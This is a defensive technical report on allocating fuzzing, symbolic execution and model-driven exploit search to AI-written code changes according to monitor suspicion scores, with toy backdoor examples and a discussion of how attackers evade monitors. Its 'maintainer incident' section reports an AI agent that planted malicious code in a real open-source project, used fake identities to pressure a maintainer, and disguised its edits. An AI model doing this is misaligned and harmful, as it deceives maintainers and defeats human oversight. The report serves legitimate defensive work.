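# Allocating fuzzing and symbolic execution across AI-written code by suspicion scores

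## Why costly checks must be rationed

AI coding agents are programs, built on language models, that take a task described in plain language, edit a software project's files and propose a change. Software teams now accept a lot of code written this way. Most of it needs only ordinary review, but a change may occasionally contain harmful behaviour that a person or the agent itself put there on purpose. Security engineers have tools that look for such behaviour by running the code, often millions of times, but these tools are slow. A team can have a language model read each change in seconds, but it can't run the slower tools overnight on eight processors for every change, so it has to decide which changes get the machine time.

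Each decision about checking covers one submission, which in this report means a proposed code change written wholly or partly by an AI system. A submission usually arrives as a pull request, a set of edits that needs approval before it is merged into the shared code.

### A login with a second password

A backdoor is hidden behaviour put into a program on purpose, which gives access to whoever knows how to set it off, or lets that person cause harm. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, list confirmed cases in widely used open-source software (PHP, ProFTPD, vsFTPd and xz) and in the built-in software of several home routers. The smallest possible example is a login function with two extra lines:

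```
def login(user, password):
    if password == "marigold":
        return True
    return password_is_correct(user, password)
```

A login function with a backdoor might accept "marigold" as the password for any account. That word is the trigger, the input or condition that activates the backdoor. The function handles every other password correctly, so a test suite that tries one right password and one wrong one will pass.

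There are two ways to catch this, and one is to read the code. A team can do this with a monitor, a fast check that it runs on every submission. The monitor can be a language model that checks the change, a static analyser (a program that inspects code without running it) or a statistical risk model. It outputs a suspicion score, which the team treats, where possible, as the probability that the submission is harmful. Any competent monitor would flag the toy example above, but real backdoors sit inside larger changes and look more like ordinary code.

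The other way is a costly check, which runs or symbolically executes the code to look for a trigger or an exploit. Fuzzing, the most common kind, means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for abnormal behaviour. A fuzzer can't call `login` on its own, so someone must write a harness, a small program that passes the generated inputs to the code under test and so determines which code the fuzzer reaches. The fuzzer also needs an oracle, a rule for which runs count as bad. The usual oracle counts a run as bad if the program crashes, which is useless here because a login that returns True doesn't crash. A better oracle for this function would flag any run in which somebody logs in with a password that isn't theirs.

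Even if restricted to strings of eight lower-case letters, a fuzzer guessing blindly would have 26⁸, or about 209 billion, candidates to try. At 10,000 runs a second, that would take about eight months. Modern fuzzers do much better by splitting a comparison into single characters and keeping each partial match, as Kokkonis and colleagues explain. In this example, they would need at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses.

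Symbolic execution treats the program's inputs as unknowns, collects the conditions along each path through the program, and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies them. One path through `login` reaches `return True`, and its only condition is that the password equals "marigold", so the solver returns "marigold" at once. In agent-driven exploit search, the third kind of costly check, a language-model agent tries to break into a running copy of the program.

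### One submission from arrival to verdict

Suppose an agent submits a pull request that tidies up the login code but includes two harmful lines among the sixty it changes. A lightweight monitor reads the change on arrival and gives it a score of 0.03. If the team has compared the monitor's past scores with actual outcomes, it can read this as roughly a 3% chance that the change is harmful. The score is above that week's threshold of 0.02, so the pipeline escalates the submission, which means it sends the change to a compute-intensive check and blocks the merge while the check runs. The escalation rate is the share of all submissions that are escalated.

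With a score of 0.01, the same change would have gone through ordinary review and merged, unless it fell into the reserved share. This is the part of the fuzzing and symbolic execution budget that a careful team spends on low-scoring submissions.

The escalated submission joins a queue because there are more flagged changes than free machines. When its turn comes, the pipeline builds the changed program, attaches a harness and runs the fuzzer or the symbolic executor for the allotted hours. If the oracle reports a violation, a person examines the input that triggered it, confirms that "marigold" opens every account, and rejects the change.

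If the check uses up its hours without finding a problem, the team still has to find out whether it exercised the change. Patch coverage, the share of changed lines that the check executed at least once, helps with this. The team may reasonably merge when coverage is high. But if the harness never called `login`, a clean result is close to worthless, and the submission goes on hold until a human reviewer or a better harness is available.

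Datadog, which sells monitoring software, already runs the first half of such a pipeline. In *From single pull requests to full software packages*, Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe an inexpensive model that screens each change and passes only the flagged ones to a more thorough investigation. That investigation gathers context about a change but does not fuzz it.

### The cost of checking everything

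Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that Datadog sees nearly 10,000 pull requests a week across its internal and external repositories, and that the number is growing quickly as developers rely on AI assistants.

In their backdoor experiments, Kokkonis and colleagues gave each program 8 processor cores for 8 hours, or 64 core-hours. Giving the same to each of the team's 10,000 weekly submissions would take 640,000 core-hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so the team would need about 3,800 cores running continuously. The experiments covered whole programs rather than single changes, so 64 core-hours is a rough guide and not a proven requirement, but it is the right order of magnitude for a serious search.

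A large firm could rent 3,800 cores, which would fit in about sixty 64-core servers. But every merge, even a one-line typo fix, would wait at least eight hours, and somebody would have to supply a working harness for every part of every repository. A person would also have to check the tool's false alarms. In the experiments, an expert had to vet an average of seven suspicious inputs per run. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary submissions a week would produce 70,000 alarms, and checking them at one minute each would be full-time work for about thirty people. Even this estimate may be too low, because the experiments used programs containing a backdoor, where the expert can stop after finding it. On clean code, the expert has to check every alarm.

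Checking every submission briefly is feasible, but it is a weak search. At 10 minutes each on one machine, 10,000 submissions a week take about 1,670 machine-hours, which ten machines can handle. How much a short check misses depends on the detection curve, which is the probability of finding an existing backdoor as a function of the hours spent. Even with backdoors that their tool could find, Kokkonis and colleagues needed an hour and a half on average, on eight cores, to hit the trigger. A ten-minute check will hit some triggers but miss the slower ones in any submission.

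A third option is to search deeply but only in a random sample. Suppose the team has 190 cores, enough to give 500 submissions a week the full 64 core-hours each, and one of the week's 10,000 submissions contains a backdoor. The sample has a 5% chance of including that submission, so 95% of the time the deep search runs only on harmless code.

Suspicion scores are an attempt to improve on that 5%. Write $q$ for the probability that the bad submission is among the 500 with the highest scores, and $D(h)$ for the value of the detection curve at $h$ hours. The chance of catching the backdoor is then

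$$P(\text{caught}) = q \times D(h).$$

The hardware and $D(h)$ are the same as for the random sample. If the monitor achieves $q = 0.6$, the team catches twelve times as many backdoors as it would by random sampling. A monitor that ranks no better than chance gives $q = 0.05$, which is no improvement. If an attacker has learned to fool the monitor, $q$ can fall below 0.05, even to zero, and random sampling would then catch more backdoors. The case for allocating by suspicion therefore depends entirely on $q$, and the reserved share protects the team if its estimate of $q$ is wrong.

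### Volume is growing faster than review

If human reviewers read every change closely, a team might not need much fuzzing or symbolic execution. The best data on whether they do comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

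Total volume at the company rose by a factor of 3.1, because more people were submitting code as well. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each one doubled. As the load grew, the share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with any written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that got automated AI review rose from roughly 19% to 84%. At a firm with Datadog's volume, 68% coverage would leave 3,200 submissions a week without human review.

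The data come from one company that was unusually keen on AI tools and set no limits on seats or tokens. The researchers regard the effects they found as an upper bound, not an industry average. They also report that the share of changes developers later reverted did not rise, and that AI-authored changes did not attract extra bug fixes in the following two weeks. These results are mildly reassuring about accidental defects, but they are almost no evidence about backdoors, because developers won't revert a backdoor they haven't noticed.

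Open-source projects look worse, if anything. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of how people and AI tools share the work there, found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a human and an AI together had received no review or comment from anyone other than the contributor.

### The maintainer incident

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, disclosed that an AI agent had tried to slip malicious code past a reviewer without instructions to do so. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation of seven models over 122 runs, in which each agent had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

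In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent opened a pull request containing malicious code on a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story, adds that a computer science student had spotted the malware and posted a warning on the project's page, where the agent's accounts argued with him.

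AISI asks for caution in interpreting this episode, with good reason. It had switched off the developers' misuse filters and deliberately allowed internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that its targets were real, and it found no resulting real-world harm. One episode under these conditions isn't enough to estimate how often an ordinary coding agent would do the same.

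AISI writes that the defence's margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The agent happened to pick a project where people were paying attention, and the review figures above suggest that many projects would have offered less resistance. Such attempts also happen outside laboratories. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports malicious contributions by an AI agent to Datadog's open-source repositories.

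### Planted backdoors and accidental flaws

Most of what researchers know about fuzzing, symbolic execution and risk scoring comes from accidental flaws, such as a missing length check, a forgotten null value or a date that overflows. Backdoors can do the same damage, but searching for them is a different task.

An accidental bug can often be triggered by a whole range of inputs, such as any file name longer than 255 characters, and a fuzzer that generates enough variety hits one of them by chance. The author of a backdoor chooses the trigger, and has every reason to choose one that ordinary use and testing won't hit. Accidental memory errors also tend to crash the program, and the fuzzer can use the crash as its oracle. Kokkonis and colleagues point out that a well-coded backdoor should not crash when triggered, so the standard oracle misses it even if the fuzzer generates the right input.

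The monitor that assigns suspicion scores can also miss deliberate sabotage. A model trained on past bugs learns where careless mistakes cluster, for example in large or hurried changes, but a saboteur can work carefully and keep the change small. A person or agent that wants a backdoor merged can see which submissions get held up and adjust the next attempt.

The distinction between accidental bugs and deliberate backdoors is not always clear. A developer who leaves a debugging password in the shipped product has written the toy example above without meaning any harm, and a check should still flag it. But the distinction matters because results on accidental bugs may not carry over to backdoors. When a fuzzer does well on accidental bugs, that is decent evidence that it can reach deep into a program. Whether it would detect a backdoor there depends on the oracle, and a crash count doesn't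 measure that.

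## Fuzzing a change for backdoors

A modern fuzzer can generate the word "marigold" quickly, but it also needs an oracle that flags the run in which the word triggers the backdoor. No such oracle existed until 2025, when Kokkonis and colleagues published ROSA, which they present as the first way to find backdoors with this kind of fuzzing. The detection figures below are all for backdoors, most of which researchers planted for the experiments. The theory of how detection grows with time comes from work on accidental bugs.

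### The fuzzing loop

To start a coverage-guided fuzzer, a developer supplies a few example inputs, called seeds. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021), which analyses bugs from Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, describes the fuzzer's loop in about a dozen lines of pseudocode. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection, changes it slightly at random and runs the program on the result. If the run ends in an error, the fuzzer reports that input. If the run reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the collection. The loop repeats, often thousands of times a second, until the time is up.

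The fuzzer adds counters to the program during compilation to measure which code a run reaches. AFL++, the open-source fuzzer that ROSA builds on, keeps one counter for each edge, meaning each jump from one block of instructions to another. If only the compiled program is available, AFL++ can run it inside an emulator and count the jumps there, which is slower.

The login example shows why the feedback matters. Suppose the fuzzer has split the comparison with "marigold" into eight single-letter comparisons, and one of the seeds is "password". A random change to the first letter produces "massword". This passes the first comparison, and the second too, because the second letter is already an "a". A blind guesser would discard "massword" as another wrong password, but a coverage-guided fuzzer saves it because it reached new edges, and will eventually try "marsword".

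A fuzzer can run for hours without covering any new code and then reach a region with several bugs. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* found this pattern in real campaigns, with occasional spikes of discoveries between long slow stretches.

When the fuzzer finally tries "marigold", the program doesn't crash. Sanitizers, which add run-time checks for memory errors and similar faults, don't help either, because no such fault occurs. The fuzzer saves the input because it reached a new line of code, but it saves many other inputs too. In the ROSA experiments, AFL++ saved an average of 167 to about 12,100 inputs, depending on the program, and without a better oracle someone would have to check them all.

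Crash detection can catch one kind of sabotage, in which an attacker plants an ordinary-looking memory bug and exploits it later. Such a bug is easier to deny than a secret password. Kokkonis and colleagues call these bugs "bugdoors" and note that standard fuzzing tools can detect them.

### Comparing system calls

ROSA replaces the crash oracle with a comparison between two runs. A program can affect the outside world only through system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program. Two wrong passwords should lead to roughly the same system calls. If the program starts a command shell for one and prints an error message for the other, something is wrong.

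The difficulty is deciding which inputs should behave alike. A person could write the rule down for a login prompt, but most programs accept too many kinds of input for that. ROSA uses the heuristic that two inputs should probably behave alike if they take similar paths through the code.

ROSA works in two phases. In the first, it fuzzes the program for one minute and stores the inputs that reach new combinations of edges. It treats these inputs as examples of normal behaviour, assuming that such a short run is unlikely to hit a secret trigger. In the second phase, ROSA fuzzes for the rest of the budget. For each new input, it finds the stored input whose set of edges differs in the fewest places and compares the types of system call that the two runs made. Suppose a new input differs from stored input A in two edges and from stored input B in three. ROSA compares it with A and raises an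 alarm if the new input caused a `read` call and A did not. It suppresses repeats of the same difference against the same stored input, which cuts the number of reports by about a factor of ten.

If the first phase is too short, ROSA misses some legitimate kinds of behaviour and later reports them as suspicious, but during a long first phase the fuzzer may hit the backdoor and store it as normal. Kokkonis and colleagues tried durations from 30 seconds to 20 minutes and chose one minute, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed backdoors. The first phase did hit the backdoor in about 6% of runs, but ROSA still caught it in the second phase whenever the fuzzer triggered it in a different way, and no run failed because of the early hit.

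A person then vets each alarm by running both inputs under a tracing tool and looking at the system calls that differ. For the real ProFTPD backdoor, the trace showed a file server starting a shell with administrator rights, which a person can recognise as wrong without much expertise. Vetting took about two minutes per input.

This oracle still depends on the harness. If the harness calls only `login`, returning True causes no system call, and the run with "marigold" looks like every other run. The difference appears only if the harness then does something a logged-in user can do, such as opening a file.

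### ROSA's results, and a much faster rival

ROSA's developers tested it on ROSARUM, a benchmark they built with 17 backdoors. Seven are authentic, four of them from router software and the others from PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The other ten are synthetic. One is a hard-coded password in sudo, the Unix tool for running commands as another user. A researcher outside the ROSA project planted the other nine in programs from *Magma* (2020), an established benchmark for comparing fuzzers, and the developers searched those programs without knowing how the backdoors worked. ROSARUM omits the xz backdoor because its trigger requires a cryptographic signature that no fuzzer can guess in reasonable time.

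Each backdoor got ten 8-hour runs. The one in the Belkin router got ten more with different seeds, bringing the total to 180 runs. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of them, or 87%. The expert had to vet seven inputs on average and 31 in the worst case.

ROSA found all 17 backdoors, but it needed human help with one. With the standard seeds for web servers, it missed the Belkin backdoor in all ten runs. It found the backdoor in seven of ten runs only after the researchers chose seeds aimed at the part of the server that reads web addresses, which was a sensible place to look.

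In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never generated an input that triggered the backdoor. The oracle detected every backdoor that the fuzzer did trigger. For backdoors like these, recognising a triggered backdoor is nearly solved, so a team gains more from better seeds and harnesses, which help the fuzzer reach the trigger, than from a better oracle. It is less certain how far this applies to other backdoors, because every backdoor in ROSARUM produces a different set of system calls when triggered, and Kokkonis and colleagues accept that a more advanced one might not.

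They also ran STRINGER, an older tool that searches a compiled program for fixed strings that look like part of a trigger, without executing the program. It found 4 of the 17 backdoors and was on average 1,928 times faster than ROSA, but it left an expert with an average of 308 strings to check, each requiring some reverse engineering.

STRINGER found only four of the seventeen backdoors (those in PHP, ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile), but ROSA was slow on all four, averaging two to five hours, and some of its runs on each failed completely. STRINGER found the libsndfile backdoor in 5 seconds, while ROSA averaged over 5 hours and failed in three runs out of ten. Seventeen cases are too few to prove that the tools complement each other, but a string search takes so little machine time that it makes sense to try it before a long fuzzing run, provided that someone has time to review the strings.

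### The detection curve

Allocating fuzzing hours requires estimating how much each additional hour raises the chance of detecting a backdoor. ROSA's average detection times, including the time for the Belkin backdoor with specialised seeds, give a rough first estimate of this detection curve. The last column shows values from a simple formula fitted to the overall average detection time of an hour and a half.

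| Time on 8 cores | Backdoors with a shorter average detection time | Share | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 of 17 | 24% | 10% |
| 1 hour | 9 of 17 | 53% | 48% |
| 5 hours | 16 of 17 | 94% | 96% |

The formula is

$$D(b) = 1 - e^{-\lambda b},$$

where $b$ is the number of hours budgeted for one submission and $\lambda$ is the detection rate per hour. An average detection time of 1.51 hours gives $\lambda = 1/1.51 \approx 0.66$.

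The reasoning behind it comes from *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020), which models a fuzzer as someone drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back. If each input has a chance $p$ of triggering the flaw, the chance that at least one of $n$ inputs triggers it is $1 - (1-p)^n$. A fuzzer that runs $r$ inputs an hour for $b$ hours makes $n = rb$ draws, and for very small $p$ the expression is almost exactly $1 - e^{-prb}$, so $\lambda = pr$. Doubling the number of machines doubles $r$ and halves the expected time to detection, if coordinating them adds no overhead.

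The urn describes blackbox fuzzing, which doesn't use feedback. With a coverage-guided fuzzer, the chance of finding a particular flaw rises during the campaign, because "massword" is a far better starting point than "password". This means $\lambda$ isn't constant, and Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias.

ROSA's figures show the same thing. For the backdoor in the database program SQLite3, ten runs took 63 minutes on average and the fastest took 33. If the rate of discovery were constant, the fastest of ten runs should take about a tenth of the average, or 6 minutes, and the chance that all ten would need more than 33 minutes would be about 1 in 200. The actual chance of finding this backdoor stays near zero for half an hour and then climbs steeply. A team that fuzzed for only ten minutes, relying on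 the formula's 15% chance of success, would probably have found nothing.

Averaging over many backdoors distorts the curve differently, because some triggers take a minute to find and others take an afternoon. The combined curve rises faster than the formula at the start and flattens sooner. The formula is therefore too low at ten minutes in the table and too high at eight hours, where it gives 99.5% and ROSA reached 87%. The flattening is severe for accidental bugs. In experiments on almost 300 open-source programs, Böhme and Falk found that finding each additional vulnerability within a fixed time required exponentially more machines, whereas finding the same vulnerabilities again in half the time required only twice as many.

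Some curves never approach 100%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that any statistical guarantee from fuzzing covers only flaws that the fuzzer can generate inputs for. Its example is an Android app that fails when the battery runs low: a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will not find this flaw in a year. A simple repair is to multiply the formula by a ceiling $c$, the probability that the trigger is within the fuzzer's reach at all:

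$$D(b) = c\,(1 - e^{-\lambda b}).$$

More hours do nothing for $c$. Better seeds and harnesses can raise it.

Runs that time out also make $\lambda$ hard to estimate. ROSA's average for ProFTPD was 3 hours 38 minutes, which would imply an 89% chance of success within 8 hours, yet only six of ten runs succeeded. That success rate implies an expected time of almost nine hours. *Magma* handles timeouts with survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that would count each timed-out run here as a bug that survived at least 8 hours. *Magma* also repeats each run ten times, because identical runs can differ greatly. A team that estimates its own curve from one run per backdoor will mostly measure this random variation.

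The formula is still useful for planning. It has only one number to estimate, and its comparison between one hour and five is about right. It shouldn't be used to decide whether a ten-minute check is worthwhile, and there is now better evidence on that question.

### Comparing the program before and after

ROSA examines only the current version of a program. A submission also comes with the version before the change, which the team already trusts to some degree. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that uses that older version to check either a single commit or a new release of a package.

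Lily first runs the new version on every input that the fuzzer saved while checking earlier versions. It records each run's profile, the set of system-call types that the run used, and treats these profiles as typical behaviour. It then fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. When a saved input produces any other profile, Lily runs that input on the old version and raises an alarm only if the old version produces a different profile.

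The 2011 vsFTPd attack illustrates the procedure. Attackers replaced the file server's official release with one that opened a remote shell for any username containing a smiley. The fuzzer generates such a username and saves it because it reaches new code. Lily flags the username because it triggers a combination of system calls that no older input produces, and that the previous release doesn't produce for the same username. Lily then matches the lines that ran against the lines that changed. The two releases differed by 1,407 lines in five files, and the report identified seven lines in one file.

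Comparing with the old version mainly removes false alarms. Kokkonis and colleagues measured this by switching off each half of the oracle in turn and running Lily on harmless changes.

| Alarm condition | False alarms, commits | False alarms, releases |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is atypical for the new version | 14% | 20% |
| Behaviour is absent from the old version | 10% | 58% |
| Both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

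Many programs behave oddly on rare inputs, but most of this oddness is also present in the old version. A new feature naturally brings new behaviour, but running the older inputs on the new version shows that much of it is now routine. Either condition alone would needlessly stop one ordinary commit in ten, which is too many for a pipeline that blocks merges, while the two together stop about one in 500.

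The dataset consists of 13 open-source programs from ROSARUM and leaves out its four router programs, which have no public source history. The researchers vetted 432 ordinary commits and 50 ordinary releases by hand to confirm they were harmless. They then added 13 backdoored commits, one per program, and put backdoors into copies of the 50 releases. They ran each check 20 times, for ten minutes each time on 4 cores.

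Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of the commit runs and 83% of the release runs, and it detected each backdoored change at least once in 20 runs. Most of the release failures came from ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile, where Lily succeeded in only about 40% of runs because the older releases had immature harnesses. On the other ten programs, it succeeded in 96% of runs.

Lily does far better in ten minutes than ROSA's times would suggest. ROSA took more than 5 hours on average to find the libsndfile backdoor with 8 cores, while Lily caught it in 13 of 20 ten-minute commit runs with 4. This is probably because Lily inherits inputs from earlier campaigns and works on projects with maintained harnesses and available source code, whereas ROSA ran compiled programs in an emulator. If so, $\lambda$ depends on the whole set-up as well as the backdoor, and a team can't copy it from a published table.

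Lily also reduces the computing needed by a team with 10,000 submissions a week. Fuzzing every submission for ten minutes on 4 cores takes about 6,700 core-hours a week, which 40 cores can supply. The ROSA budget would need 3,800 cores. At Lily's false-alarm rate for commits, reviewers would face about 20 false alarms a week. A short check of every submission is therefore feasible for projects with good harnesses, and suspicion scores matter for deciding which submissions get longer searches and harness work.

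### How far to trust the ten-minute check

The 90% detection rate applies to backdoors that a fuzzer is known to be able to trigger, since all 13 come from the benchmark on which ROSA had already succeeded. Across 337 ordinary code-changing commits, Kokkonis and colleagues' fuzzer reached an average of only about 32% of the changed code. It fully covered some commits and reached very little of others, mostly because the project's harness at the time didn't exercise the part of the program that had changed. As a crude estimate, the detection rate for a backdoor hidden in a randomly chosen changed line would be nearer 30% than 90%. With modern harnesses, however, the fuzzer typically covered almost all of the changed code.

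Longer runs don't make up for this. Extending the check to as much as 60 minutes raised detection only slightly and brought a few more false alarms. Under the simple formula, a check that succeeds 83% of the time in ten minutes should be practically certain to succeed in an hour. The small gain suggests that most of the remaining misses come from a low ceiling, so a team that sees low patch coverage after ten minutes should work on the harness before it runs the fuzzer for longer.

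The false-alarm rate may not hold for AI-written code either. Of the 17 false alarms on commits, 12 came from four PHP merges with huge, scattered changes, and one came from a change to a fuzzing harness. Coding agents can also produce sweeping refactorings, and a team that accepts many of them can expect a rate above one in 500. On releases, 40 of the 43 false alarms came from two libsndfile updates that Lily flagged every time, so the 4.3% rate is a poor estimate for a typical release.

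Lily finds only backdoors that a change introduces. It treats a backdoor already in the old version as existing behaviour, so Kokkonis and colleagues recommend auditing the project once with ROSA before relying on Lily. The stored inputs also need protection. When the researchers simulated an attacker who had added 100 backdoor-triggering inputs to the store, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode, which discards stored inputs whose behaviour differs between the two versions, restored the original detection rates but raised false alarms to about 3% and 18% respectively. They suggest using this mode on a random sample of changes.

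Splitting an attack over several commits did not help the attackers in the one real case reproduced. In 2021, attackers committed a backdoor to PHP, saw it removed and then put it back. Lily caught both insertions in 80% of runs and raised no alarm at the removal. No one has yet tested Lily on live projects while agents or people submit code.

### Reading a clean result

A clean run should lower a submission's suspicion score by an amount that depends on the detection curve. If the score before the check was $s$ and the check would have caught a backdoor with probability $D$, the score afterwards is

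$$\frac{s(1-D)}{1-sD}.$$

For a submission with a score of 0.03 and a check with $D = 0.9$, the result is about 0.003. If the harness never reached the changed lines, $D$ is near zero and the score stays near 0.03, however many hours the fuzzer ran.

*STADS* (2018) offers another way to judge a clean run, without a benchmark of known backdoors. It treats fuzzing like an ecologist's survey of species. If the last million inputs all reached familiar code, the next one probably will too. The chance that it reaches anything new is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new flaw. In one campaign, that limit had fallen to about 1 in 50 million after 100 hours.

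This probability is hard to estimate. The usual method counts the pieces of code that exactly one input has reached and divides by the number of inputs. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a hypothetical program in which the hundredth input reaches about a thousand new pieces of code at once. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The paper's alternative counts the inputs that reached code no other input reached, and gives 0.03. On eight real programs, its typical error was a fifth of the older method's. In the other direction, Böhme and colleagues found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing can badly understate the risk when a fuzzer uses coverage feedback, in which case an engineer who trusts them will stop fuzzing far too early.

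The estimate gives the chance that the fuzzer's next random input hits something new. For an accidental bug, this helps indicate how likely other people are to stumble on it. For a backdoor, even a perfect estimate wouldn't measure the risk, because whoever planted "marigold" will type it correctly the first time. A figure of 1 in 50 million is a reason to stop fuzzing with the same seeds and harness, and to spend the remaining hours on new ones or on a different method.

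## Symbolic execution and agent-driven exploit search on flagged changes

A fuzzer uses the results of earlier runs to choose new inputs, so it works poorly when every wrong input produces the same behaviour. Symbolic execution and agent-driven exploit search are also resource-intensive, but they start from the code itself. A symbolic executor calculates which input would lead down a given path, while in agent-driven exploit search a language model reads the change and proposes an attack. Most of the measurements below concern flaws that resemble accidental bugs, although a few of the flaws were backdoors.

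### Solving for the trigger

Suppose a submission to an online shop adds this function, which returns a customer's discount in per cent:

```
def discount(order_id, day):
    key = order_id * 7 + day
    if key == 9131:
        if day > 28:
            return 100
    return 0
```

A symbolic executor replaces the order number and the day with unknowns, $o$ and $d$, and records the value of `key` as $7o + d$. At each `if`, it splits the run in two and records what must be true on each side. Each path therefore has a path condition, the set of conditions an input must satisfy to follow that path.

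| Path condition | Discount |
|---|---|
| $7o + d \neq 9131$ | 0 |
| $7o + d = 9131$ and $d \leq 28$ | 0 |
| $7o + d = 9131$ and $d > 28$ | 100 |

The solver then finds values that satisfy each condition or shows that none exist. If days run from 1 to 31, the condition for the 100% discount has exactly one solution, $o = 1300$ and $d = 31$, which means order 1300 is free if it is placed on the 31st.

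A fuzzer guessing blindly among a million order numbers and 31 days has 31 million combinations to try, which takes up to 52 minutes at 10,000 runs a second. A solver needs a fraction of a second, and longer order numbers would barely slow it down.

Like fuzzing, symbolic execution needs an oracle to flag the bad run. In this example, a rule that no order may be free would be enough. For other programs, the team could run the program on the solver's inputs and compare its system calls, as ROSA does.

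### Too many paths

Each `if` that tests an independent condition doubles the number of paths. Thirty of them give $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, paths, which would take more than 12 days to explore at 1,000 paths a second. Ten more would raise that to about 35 years. A loop is worse, because it can add a separate path for each possible number of iterations.

The usual remedy is concolic execution, which combines concrete and symbolic runs. The tool runs the program on a real input and records the condition that the input met at each branch. It then reverses one condition, keeps those before it, and uses the solver to find an input that satisfies them all. A run through 30 branches needs at most 30 solver calls, and each solution leaves the original path at a different branch. Starting from order 500 on day 12, the tool would need one call to find an order that passes the test on `key`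 and another to find the free order.

A fuzzer can supply the real inputs. Fuzzers quickly get past easy conditions, such as checks on the first few bytes of a file format, so the tool can save its solver calls for branches where the fuzzer is stuck. The tool then adds its solutions to the fuzzer's collection of inputs.

The tool can also focus on what a submission changed. *Shadow Symbolic Execution with Java PathFinder* (2018) describes a method that runs the old and new versions together. At a changed `if`, both versions can enter the branch, both can skip it, only the old one can enter, or only the new one can, so the method splits the run four ways. Suppose the old shop code tested `key == 0` and the new code tests `key == 9131`. The method would use the solver to look for an order that fails the old test and passes the new one. However, it starts from an existing input and explores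 only some of the possible differences, depending on that input.

Symbolic execution suits a flagged change that is short, has few loops and checks its input for a narrow condition, such as a computed number, a date range or a simple checksum. Fuzzing works better on long parsing code full of loops. Solvers can't handle some conditions at all, such as a match against a cryptographic hash.

Team Atlanta, a group of university and Samsung researchers, evaluated the leading open symbolic execution tools, including SymCC and SWAT, and found that none was ready for large real-world programs without substantial engineering. A team without that engineering expertise is unlikely to get much from symbolic execution on its first try.

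### A model proposes and a run confirms

In agent-driven exploit search, a model's claim that code is dangerous counts only once an input makes the program misbehave. All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain (2025), by a team led from Texas A&M University, describes a simple version of this search. The model receives the code change and the harness, then writes a short Python script that builds an input. The system runs the harness on that input. If the program doesn't misbehave, the system gives the model a record of which functions ran and which branches they took, and the model tries again. After five failed rounds, the system switches to another company's model.

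On `discount`, a model would probably notice the unusual number 9131, do the division and suggest order 1300. If it got the arithmetic wrong, the run would show a discount of 0 and the model could correct itself.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026) describes two flaws, planted in the data-transfer program curl, that no system in a large competition found. Triggering them required calculations such as bit shifts or AES encryption, which the models kept getting wrong. Solvers handle bit shifts easily, which is a reason to let the agent call one.

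### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran that competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang and colleagues' paper is the fullest account of the competition and draws on the teams' code and the organisers' records. Several competitors, including the winning team's leader, co-wrote the paper.

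Of the 48 scored challenges, 32 were delta scans, in which the system received a project with a newly merged change and had six hours to find flaws the change had introduced. The other 16 were full scans of a whole project and lasted twelve hours each. The changes with planted flaws ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines, so they were larger than most pull requests but otherwise similar to what a team would escalate.

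A system could score by submitting an input that triggered a flaw, submitting a patch, judging whether a static analyser's warning was real, or bundling findings that belonged to the same flaw. Patches earned the most points. Late submissions lost up to half their value, and incorrect submissions reduced the score for the whole challenge. Each team had $85,000 for cloud machines and $50,000 for language models.

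The organisers supplied harnesses, and five further challenges without them were not scored. The results therefore show what these systems can do when they are given harnesses.

All seven teams ran many fuzzers in parallel, but only Team Atlanta added concolic execution. Five teams had agents that tried to write bug-triggering inputs directly. The other two, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, relied on fuzzers to find those inputs and used models mainly to write starting inputs.

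The balance varied a lot among the five. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a competitor's best guess before the results came out, estimated that Fuzzing Brain got about 90% of its triggering inputs straight from models and fell back on fuzzing when they failed. Theori (2025), a security company, built a complete route to a working exploit that used neither fuzzing nor symbolic execution, although it also ran fuzzers alongside. Trail of Bits, also a security company, relied mainly on fuzzers. It ran short campaigns on a sample of the harnesses and used models to write inputs for the fuzzers.

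### Reliability decided the ranking

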